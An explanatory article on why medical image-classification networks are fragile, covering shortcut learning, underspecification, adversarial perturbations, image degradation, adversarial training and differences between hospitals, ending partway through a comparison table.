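# Fragility of deep learning models in medicine and training them with physician knowledge

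## How diagnostic networks learn and why a high test score can mislead

Deep learning builds a program, called a neural network, by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs match a set of worked examples. In medicine the examples are mostly images and signals, such as chest X-rays, photographs of the retina or heart tracings, each with a diagnosis attached. The trained network takes a new image and returns a probability of disease. Such networks have matched specialists on a range of published tests, but they are fragile in two ways. A change to the image too small for a person to notice can reverse the answer, and accuracy can fall when the images come from a scanner, hospital or patient group that the examples did not include. Many researchers have tried to fix this by giving networks more of what physicians know than the diagnosis alone. Judging those attempts requires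 some understanding of how a network learns from a diagnosis and what the usual test measures.

### From image to probability

A digital image is a grid of numbers, in the simplest case one brightness value per pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, such as setting negative values to zero. The results become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer turns its sums into a probability for each possible diagnosis. The network's ability to recognize pneumonia comes from its weights rather than from a written description of what the disease looks like. The weights start out random or come from a network already trained on everyday photographs.

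Training sets the weights. *A Deep Learning Approach for the Morphological Recognition of Reactive Lymphocytes*, a study of blood-cell images, gives the standard recipe. The network processes some training images, and a formula called the loss compares its probabilities with the labels that pathologists assigned. For one image the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. At p = 0.9 the loss is 0.11; at p = 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident errors cost the most. The program then computes the gradient, which tells for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation does this from the last layer back to the first. Every weight then takes a small step against its gradient:

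new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the cycle repeats many times. The calculation uses only the images and their labels. If a weight change that makes the network respond to a ruler beside a tumour lowers the loss as much as one that makes it respond to the tumour itself, the calculation does not distinguish between them.

A large network can memorise its training images, so a low training loss proves little. Developers therefore set aside a validation set, which they use for periodic checks during training but not to change the weights, as *Clinicians' Guide to Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* explains. They also hold out a test set that stays untouched until the end. Developers usually assign cases to these sets at random. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural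 Networks*, the test cases are then independent of the training cases but come from the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). In a hospital dataset, that means the same scanners, the same kinds of patient and the same labelling habits. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about average performance on future data from the same source. It doesn't cover out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that differ from the training data in some stated way, which needs a separate test.

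### What the scores mean

Suppose a network scores ten patients, four of whom have the disease, and the clinic treats every score of 0.5 or more as positive.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Has the disease | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

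Sensitivity is the share of sick patients with a positive result, here three of four, or 75%, because the network misses F. Specificity is the share of healthy patients with a negative result, four of six. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, three of five. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right, four of five.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains 24 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the sick patient has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

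Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, while sensitivity and specificity are more or less stable for a given test, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. If the same network is used in a screening programme where 40 people in 1,000 are sick, it finds 30 of them but also flags 320 healthy people. Its positive predictive value falls from 60% to about 9%, while its AUC stays the same. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities are correct. If every score in the table were halved, the AUC would still be 0.875, but no patient would reach the cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) sorts 32 measures into five domains, with calibration and clinical utility separate from the ability to rank patients.

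### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on test pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. It could have classified the original training and test pictures just as well by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

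A classifier that uses a shortcut can also outscore one that uses only the true sign of disease on a held-out test, so a developer who chooses by that score can pick the wrong one. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, restate a formula for the accuracy of a simple classifier that adds two features, which can be used to work through an example. Suppose the true sign places sick and healthy patients, on average, one standard deviation either side of the midpoint, and a scanner mark places them two standard deviations either side. A classifier that uses only the true sign is right for 84% of patients anywhere. One that adds both features, each weighted by its strength, is right for 99% of patients whose mark agrees with their disease and 9% of those whose mark conflicts with it. If the mark agrees in 95% of the hospital's cases,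 the classifier with the shortcut scores 94% on a random held-out test and the other scores 84%. Where the mark agrees only half the time, the classifier with the shortcut drops to 54%, while the other stays at 84%.

Medical images contain many such cues. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists the chest drain, a tube that physicians insert to treat a collapsed lung and that networks use as a sign of the condition. A network that relies on it will do worst on untreated patients. A metal token on the film can also reveal the hospital. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for such reliance without guessing the cue in advance. They trained networks on chest X-rays with different parts blacked out and tested each network on images with the same masking. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.93, even with a box over the whole lung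 area. A radiology resident who read images with the lungs blacked out recognised 2 of 35 cases of disease. He was only one reader, lacked the clinical context he would normally have, and found some of the complete images hard too, but the gap is far too wide for these limitations to explain.

Other diseases can also act as shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single finding to real chest X-rays. This also shifted the predicted probability of other findings in every diagnostic model they tested. Some of that shift may be correct, because the radiologists who checked the edited images often saw an enlarged heart that the prompt had not specified.

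The newest systems have the same weakness. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models that answer typed questions about a picture. The models were right on 83% to 89% of images that contained a lesion. After the researchers painted the lesion out, the models still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images, while they reported a lesion on 9% to 31% of images that never had one. Automatic erasure can leave traces, so specialists checked a sample. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time. Testing only on unaltered images could not have revealed this, because a model that answers from the question or the surrounding anatomy also gets those images right.

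A researcher may be able to identify which hospital an image came from by examining a network's internal values, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that this alone does not show that the network's diagnosis relies on that information.

### Underspecification

In the scanner example, the shortcut raises the test score. Often a shortcut doesn't affect the score, and then chance determines which rule the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic model, in which early case counts determine only the growth rate. This equals the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the number of days a patient stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five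 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with ten days, so both fit the early data perfectly. The forecasts diverge later, and in the paper's own example their peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

The researchers looked for the same thing in real networks by retraining a model several times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one particular behaviour. On everyday photographs, 50 copies of one network had almost the same accuracy, 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Their accuracy varied more on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

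The study's main medical case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random starting point for the last phase of training. AUC varied more between copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than it did on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and sampling noise was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera would have received different risk estimates depending on which copy the developer shipped, and the developer could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

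The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The variation looked systematic for type IV on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03), but chance could account for it for type II, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. They found a stronger pattern in genetics, where 1,000 predictors of eye pressure performed about equally well on British participants. The correlation between a predictor's rank among British participants and its rank among non-British participants was only 0.135.

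Later work confirms the effect and shows that its size varies a good deal. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), retraining with new seeds moved the AUC of two chest X-ray models by 0.001 or less, while a third, CheXWorld, fell from 0.616 with the original seed to an average of 0.579. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.024 from earlier medical imaging studies. Their simulations imply that with a typical value of 0.01, one method's one-point lead over another is quite likely to be false however large the test set. The simulations use figures from datasets of a few hundred cases, and the spread may well be smaller in large ones. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable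 performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient, so stable averages can also hide disagreement about individuals. More capable networks disagreed less, mainly because they were more accurate.

### Two kinds of fragility

A network that passed its held-out test can still fail because of adversarial examples or distribution shift. An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately computed change that makes the model answer wrongly. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives later, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, trace such shifts to the type of imaging, the scanning protocol, the patients and the passage of time.

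The standard defence against adversarial examples can make a network rely more on shortcuts. It trains the network on such examples, which favours features that a small change cannot flip, such as a bright metal token, over fainter ones, such as the haze of an early pneumonia. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reported this increase in reliance on spurious features. Wang and colleagues have since found conditions under which the effect reverses. When the shortcut agrees with the label only moderately often, and the attack limits how far each input value may move, training on the altered data reduces reliance on the shortcut across a broad range of cases. When the agreement is very strong, this training helps only if the true sign is easy to detect. The analysis covers simple linear classifiers and synthetic data, so it is a reason to test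 for both failures but not a basis for predicting how any particular X-ray model will behave.

Removing a shortcut does not guarantee resistance to small changes either. A network may correctly base its answer on the lung alone and still react strongly to slight differences in brightness inside the lung. D'Amour and colleagues showed in a simplified network how arbitrary such weak points are. A small shift computed against one model tripled its error but barely affected another model with the same held-out performance.

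### What a diagnosis label leaves out

The label "pneumonia" is a single yes or no for an image of perhaps a quarter of a million pixels. If a true sign and a shortcut occur together in every training case, a rule based on either produces the same probabilities and the same loss, so longer training on those cases cannot show which rule is right. More cases help only if some contain the sign or the shortcut without the other, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually keep systematic biases. The information needed to tell the sign from the shortcut has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

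Physicians know more about a case than its diagnosis label records. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" also knows where it is and what made her think so. Physician knowledge here means information from physicians or medical texts that goes beyond the diagnosis label of each training case. *Medical-informed machine learning* describes several early uses of such knowledge, from rough expert outlines on retinal photographs to clinical guidelines built into the training of a model that analyses finger-tapping videos.

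Physicians can outline the part of an image that should, or should not, decide the diagnosis. An eye tracker can record where they look, and for how long, as they read images. They can also name the findings that lead to a diagnosis, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung, state rules that connect findings or measurements to diagnoses, or choose which inputs a model should receive. Once a model is trained, they can review its answers and the apparent reasons for them, mark what is wrong, and have it trained again.

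## Testing and training a model against small changes to the image

Physicians can also tell a developer which changes to an image do not affect the diagnosis. A broken wrist is still broken if the X-ray is slightly darker, so a model that changes its answer with the exposure is wrong on one of the two images. The developer can test for these errors without new patients by making such changes to the existing test images and measuring how far accuracy falls.

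### Setting up the test

The first step is to choose which changes to make, and this depends on the disease. Turning a photograph of a mole upside down changes nothing medically relevant, but mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, which is a real but rare abnormality. A blur that leaves a large pleural effusion obvious can hide a hairline fracture. Physicians therefore need to look at altered images and judge how large each change can be before the diagnosis can no longer be read from the image. Without that limit, a model's accuracy may fall only because the disease is no longer visible.

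The developer then fixes the sizes of the changes and their units before seeing any results, and runs the finished model on the original test images and on altered copies at each size. Usually only some of a clinic's images are noisy or crooked, so Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, altered a fifth of the test images, then two fifths, and so on up to all of them. At each share they drew 200 random selections of images and averaged the error rate. They tilted images by random angles of up to 90 degrees. A physician could hardly read an image tilted close to 90 degrees either, which shows why the physicians' limit matters.

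Ordinary changes to an image, such as noise, blur, compression, rotation and changes in exposure, need a separate test from adversarial examples, whose changes are computed to cause errors. A model can perform well on images with random noise and still fail completely on images with a computed change of the same size.

### Computing the most damaging change

An attack uses the gradient in the opposite way to training: the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

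x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel got brighter. The sign function reduces each of these values to plus or minus one, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel's brightness therefore changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

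A linear model shows why such a small amount is enough. Its score is the sum of each pixel value times a weight, and the probability of disease is 1/(1 + e^−score). An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps of grey and that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by one grey level, 1/255, and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. All the effects add up:

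50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

A patient with a score of 0.99 has a predicted probability of 73%. The attack lowers the score to −0.98 and the probability to 27% without changing any pixel by more than one grey level.

Random noise of the same size barely changes this model's score. If every pixel moves one grey level up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. With all weights equal in size, the typical shift in the score is 0.01 × √50,176 / 255, or about 0.009, which is 224 times smaller than the shift from the attack. The probability moves by about 0.2 percentage points. A developer who adds random noise and sees no change therefore still doesn't know how the model behaves in the worst case.

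Deep networks are not linear, but many are built from pieces that are. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give this as the usual explanation for adversarial examples, and add that overfitting and unfinished training are not the cause. Because the gradient of a deep network changes as the image changes, a single step can miss the worst direction. The iterated form, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

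xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to within ε of its original value.

A model can withstand the one-step attack and still fail under PGD. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested networks that detect malaria parasites in blood-cell images. They compressed one network, Swin-Tiny, to fit on a portable device by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers. The compressed model was right on 97.9% of unaltered images and held up against the one-step attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% under PGD, so the rounding did not provide the protection that some engineers had hoped for. A network can resist a single step merely because its loss is irregular close to the image and one gradient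 points the wrong way, which researchers call gradient masking. If a test uses only the one-step attack, gradient masking can look like real stability.

### How far accuracy falls

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, measured how small changes to three kinds of cancer image affect a network's accuracy. They trained separate networks to classify 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms, and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI from a single institution, then attacked each network with PGD. The accuracies on unaltered images in the table are calculated from the drops they report.

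| Largest change per pixel | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one grey level. Joel and colleagues rescaled their images to unit variance, so the visible change may have been even smaller. Half the cases in each dataset were cancer, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The attacked networks scored much lower because a computed change pushes the model towards the wrong answer instead of just hiding the right one.

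Some images flipped more easily than others. When Joel and colleagues removed the fifth of the test images that needed the smallest change to flip, accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. The networks therefore misclassified the easily flipped images more often even without an attack. A clinic could send such cases to a radiologist, although a gain of that size would require the radiologist to read a fifth of the images.

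### Are medical images more vulnerable than photographs?

The same experiment included two everyday datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). At a change of 0.002, accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points on the digits and 4.2 points on the photographs, compared with 48 to 62 points on the medical images. The networks misclassified most images only when the change exceeded 0.07 for the digits and 0.01 for the photographs. Joel and colleagues concluded that medical models are more vulnerable.

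Researchers have offered several possible reasons for this. Hasan and colleagues cite work that points to the standardised look of medical scans, the overlap between the diseased area and its background, and the scarcity of labelled cases. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, suggests that the networks rely on fine patterns that clinicians cannot see and that small changes easily disrupt. *Robustness in deep learning models for medical diagnostics*, a 2024 survey by Javed, El-Sappagh and Abuhmed, lists the overfitting of large networks to limited data among the causes of poor robustness in general. This is hard to reconcile with Finlayson and colleagues' statement that adversarial examples do not come from overfitting.

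Finlayson and colleagues' own reasons are mostly about how easy an attack would be. A self-driving car's camera records a road sign from changing angles and in changing light, and an altered sign has to fool the car in all of them. A hospital takes X-rays in a fixed position with a fixed exposure, so the attacker's change has to work only under those conditions. Many medical models start from the same few networks trained on everyday photographs, which helps an attacker build a good imitation of the target model. Specialists also often disagree about borderline cases, so a wrong answer on one would not look suspicious.

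Joel and colleagues' figures establish that these three medical networks were fragile, but not that medical images as such are the reason. Other differences could have contributed. Handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, so a shift of one grey level barely affects the features that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The cancer networks were only about 75% to 86% accurate before the images were changed, so many of their cases probably lay close to the cut-off. The datasets also differ in the original size of their images, and the linear example shows that the number of pixels matters when the change per pixel is fixed.

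By contrast, in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary network for mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels kept its accuracy above 50% under attack until ε reached 5. They suggest that high resolution makes attacks harder, but part of the explanation may be how ε is measured. They name the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, as the common way to limit an attack. If they used it with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 5 spread evenly over a million pixels is about 0.005 per pixel, close to the sizes at which Joel and colleagues' mammogram network failed. The newer network still did better than that one, but by much less than comparing 5 with 0.004 would suggest. A value of ε is hard to interpret without the norm, the pixel scale and the image size.

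### Who would attack a diagnostic model?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that people have a financial motive to alter medical images. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already bill for more than the patient's condition justifies by choosing higher-paying codes, and insurers respond by demanding test results as proof. If insurers start to require that an algorithm confirm the diagnosis, a provider can get paid by altering the image. The financial incentive is larger in drug trials. Regulators increasingly accept changes on scans as evidence that a drug works, and one study put the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval.

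A cheat could send in another patient's scan, but this is easier to catch. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. An adversarial change leaves the distinctive features intact. Hospitals are also slow to update their software. As late as 2013, most used a disease coding system from 1978, although a revision had been available since 1990.

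One argument against worrying about attacks on medical models is that few people have both the motive and the access to carry them out. Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024), in *RoMIA*, argue that regulation and the safeguards around medical data may make attacks much less of a concern in medicine than elsewhere. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), introducing a policy article in *Science* on medical attacks, noted that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) recommends asking whether the person who sends data to the algorithm has different interests from the person who runs it, and concedes that in many settings their interests may not differ.

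Keeping a network's weights secret can help protect it, but not reliably. An attack that uses the weights, as the formulas above do, is called a white-box attack. An attacker without them can train a substitute network, compute the change on that and hope it transfers to the original, which is one form of black-box attack. Hasan and colleagues' compressed malaria model fell to 0% accuracy under the white-box attack but kept 81% against a transferred one. However, Finlayson and colleagues attacked networks for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and report that both kinds of attack were highly successful on all three. Developers can find out how much protection secrecy gives their own model only by running a transfer test on it.

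How much weight a buyer gives this test should therefore depend on how the model will be used. Few people have a reason to attack a model that sorts a hospital's own scans by urgency. But if a model decides whether an insurer pays the hospital, the hospital profits from a particular answer and controls the image file before the model receives it. For that use, failure under a computed attack seems close to disqualifying, at least without an independent check on the images.

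### Ordinary changes

Medical images can degrade unintentionally, as when a nurse photographs a screen with a phone, a messaging app compresses the file, or a viewer program automatically sharpens the contrast. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They used 640 X-rays, 46% with a fracture, and made 44 altered versions of the set. The table gives some of the results.

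| Version of the images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Slight blur (strength 0.5) | 90.3% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Stronger blur (strength 2.0) | 76.3% | 90.9% | 68.2% |
| Strongest grey noise | 77.3% | 88.1% | 70.3% |
| JPEG compression, strength 70 | 86.1% | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| JPEG compression, strength 90 | 76.6% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
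| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 53.9% | 93.5% |
| Screenshot, 900 × 1,050 pixels | 86.3% | 86.1% | 84.4% |
| Screenshot, 550 × 780 pixels | 82.8% | 90.2% | 76.7% |
| Whole X-ray reduced to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 91.5% | 63.5% |

The network was nearly as accurate with the stronger blur as with the strongest contrast enhancement, but it made different kinds of errors. With the blur, it missed 27 of the 295 fractures and raised 125 false alarms. With the contrast enhancement, it missed 136 fractures and raised only 11 false alarms. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would overlook this difference, though only the contrast enhancement would send large numbers of people home with a broken wrist. This enhancement boosts contrast separately in each small area of the image and is meant to help human readers. Lin and colleagues advise against giving such images to a network that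 has not trained on them.

Small shifts of the frame around the bone did less harm, and a different way of converting the original 12-bit files to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The few answers that changed with the conversion came from cases where the network's output had already been borderline. In their discussion, Lin and colleagues write that files compressed by up to 70% still give 90% accuracy, but their table shows 86%.

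They also looked for a general rule that would predict accuracy from image quality. One of their measures, structural similarity, compares the altered image with the original and equals 1 when the two are identical. Across all the changes except contrast enhancement, average accuracy fell steadily as similarity fell. But similarity is a poor guide for comparing different kinds of change. A blur of strength 1.5 left similarity at 0.95 and accuracy at 81%, while reducing the whole X-ray to a width of 1,000 pixels cut similarity to 0.81 and left accuracy at 87%. Blurring removes the thin lines that mark a fracture, which has little effect on a general measure of similarity. A developer therefore cannot use one similarity limit for every kind of change. Some of the lost accuracy may also be unavoidable. The correct labels came from the unaltered X-rays, so the network is marked wrong for missing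 a fracture even when the blur hides it from everyone.

A model that does well on another institution's images can still fail when those images are changed slightly. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* describes a test of the network that won a 2017 competition to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. The network did well on more than 1,400 images from the competition's validation set and more than 1,200 from a separate collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The researchers then rotated, flipped and inverted the images, moved the marker that technicians place on the film, and adjusted brightness, contrast and resolution. A moved marker or an upside-down hand would hardly mislead a radiologist, but 57% of the network's estimates on the altered Digital Hand Atlas images contained clinically significant errors, many of them large enough to change the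 diagnosis.

Photographs of X-rays combine several of these changes. Anand and colleagues trained six networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them on smartphone photographs of chest X-rays. All six had an AUC 10% to 14% lower on the photographs than on the original digital images.

### Training on altered images

The simplest remedy for an ordinary change is to include it in the training data, which is called augmentation. The label stays the same if physicians agree that the altered image still shows the disease. Chuah and colleagues replaced a share of their training images with noisy, blurred, rotated, tilted or contrast-adjusted copies and trained ten different network designs on each mixture. With small shares, the networks did about as well as before on clean images and significantly better on altered ones. For rotation, tilt and blur, the reported p-value is 0.000977,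 or 1/1,024, which is what a one-sided paired test on ten networks gives when all ten improve. Part of the study used chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, too coarse for most real diagnoses, so the finding that the networks did no worse on clean images needs confirming at full resolution.

Anand and colleagues combined three steps for their smartphone photographs. They added simulated glare, tilt and the wavy interference patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen. They then continued training on mixtures of the original X-rays and 500 images from another source. Before each diagnosis, they filtered out part of the finest detail in the image, which contains most of the noise. Together these steps raised the AUC on the photographs by 3% to 5% and cut misclassifications by 22.6% on average, recovering less than half of the loss caused by the photographs. Anand and colleagues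 acknowledge that the simulated effects may have worked best because the test images were photographs. Augmentation protects against changes the developer anticipated, and Lin and colleagues consider it impractical to train on every kind of noise.

Adversarial training applies the same idea to computed changes. It looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each image:

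min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε means the change stays within the limit. Because the formula minimises a maximum, it is called a min-max problem. In practice, the program alternates between running PGD for a few steps on each training image to approximate the maximum and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used seven steps, which requires roughly eight gradient calculations for every one in ordinary training.

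In the linear model, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attack always shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training amounts to keeping that sum small. If the network in the earlier example could reach the same score of 0.99 with half that sum, the same attack would lower the patient's predicted probability to about 50% instead of 27%.

A network trained against small changes relies more on signs that such changes cannot flip, which also explains why it is less accurate on unaltered images. If early pneumonia appears as a haze that brightens several thousand pixels by half a grey level each, an attacker who may change every pixel by a full grey level can erase the haze or add it to an image of a healthy lung. A network that has learned to ignore the haze then misses patients it could have identified from unaltered images.

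Joel and colleagues trained their three cancer networks on batches in which half the images were adversarial. Accuracy under an attack of size 0.002 rose from 27% to 68% for CT, from 28% to 63% for mammography and from 24% to 87% for MRI. They write that the networks did not fully regain their original accuracy, though the MRI network appears to have done so, judging by their figures. The protection weakened as the attack grew beyond the size used in training.

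Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried to get protection against both kinds of change at once. Their method, robust training with data augmentation or RTDA, gives the network three versions of every image: the original x, an ordinarily altered copy g(x), and an adversarial copy x + δ*. The loss has two parts:

L(f(x + δ*), y) + λ · JSD( f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ*) )

The first part penalises wrong answers on the adversarial copy. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averages the network's three predictions and measures how far each one is from that average. It is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for all three versions, and λ sets its weight. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, applied the first part to the clean image, which preserved accuracy on clean images but gave weaker protection against attacks.

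The results differed between the three datasets. On chest X-rays, plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than RTDA under strong attacks, and neither method reduced accuracy on clean images. On mammograms, RTDA did better than every other method up to an ε of 8, and it also improved accuracy on clean images. On lung ultrasound, both methods lost some accuracy on clean images. RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, where RobustAugMix fell to around 30%, but plain adversarial training did at least as well as RTDA throughout. The 3,119 ultrasound images came from only 195 videos, and if frames from one video were in both the training and the test set, all the ultrasound figures are too high. These methods therefore reduce accuracy on clean images in some tasks but not others, and a developer has to measure the effect on the task at hand.

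Plain adversarial training gave little protection against an ordinary change in contrast. On the X-rays, it left networks about as sensitive to that change as networks with no special training, while simple contrast augmentation worked best. RTDA came second in many of these comparisons, and on the X-rays it was the only method that both handled changed contrast well and strongly resisted attacks. However, the researchers produced the contrast changes by computer, and RTDA's training had included the same kind of change. A different hospital's scanner would also alter sharpness, noise and framing, in combinations that nobody had chosen in advance.

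## Testing and training a model for new scanners, hospitals and patients

When a model is used at another hospital, the images and patients differ, and the labels may not mean the same thing. Each of these changes affects the model's scores differently, so a buyer who knows what has changed can partly predict which published figures will still hold.

### How hospitals differ

The most obvious difference between sites is in image acquisition, which covers the scanner, its settings and the software that processes its output. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) explains that the image features a network learns to use at one site may be weaker in images from another. In *Weakly supervised deep learning model with size constraint for prostate cancer detection* (2024), the performance of models that find prostate cancer on MRI fell by 28% on average, and by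 up to 61%, on scans from two other sources. A different scanner can also do harm without lowering the AUC. If it raises every patient's score by the same amount, the patients' ranking stays the same, but the predicted probabilities become too high and more healthy patients exceed the cut-off.

Disease frequency can differ enormously. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels gave pneumonia on 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. If sick patients look the same at two hospitals, and healthy patients do too, a change in frequency leaves the AUC alone. It does make the predicted probabilities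 wrong, because the correct odds of disease for any given image change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] ÷ [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

Here p is the share of patients with the disease. When p rises from 1.2% at the NIH to 34.2% at Mount Sinai, the factor is about 43, so an image that indicates a 5% risk at the NIH indicates a 69% risk at Mount Sinai. Predictive values change just as much. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off of their NIH-trained network to catch 95% of cases at each hospital. Its positive predictive value was 1.5% at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, even though its specificity was slightly lower at Mount Sinai. A new site can correct the probabilities by recalibrating the model on its own patients.

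A model's performance also depends on the patient population and referral practice. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which physicians request for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The AUC rises if the new hospital's cases are more advanced and obvious, and falls if they are subtler or if patients without the disease have conditions that resemble it.

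Labelling practice can change a model's scores even when its answers stay the same. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. If the model flagged an image, the same answer could therefore count as correct at one hospital and as a false alarm at another.

| What differs | Example | AUC | Calibration | Positive predictive value |
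|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image acquisition | Another manufacturer's scanner | Usually falls | Usually gets worse | Follows sensitivity and specificity |
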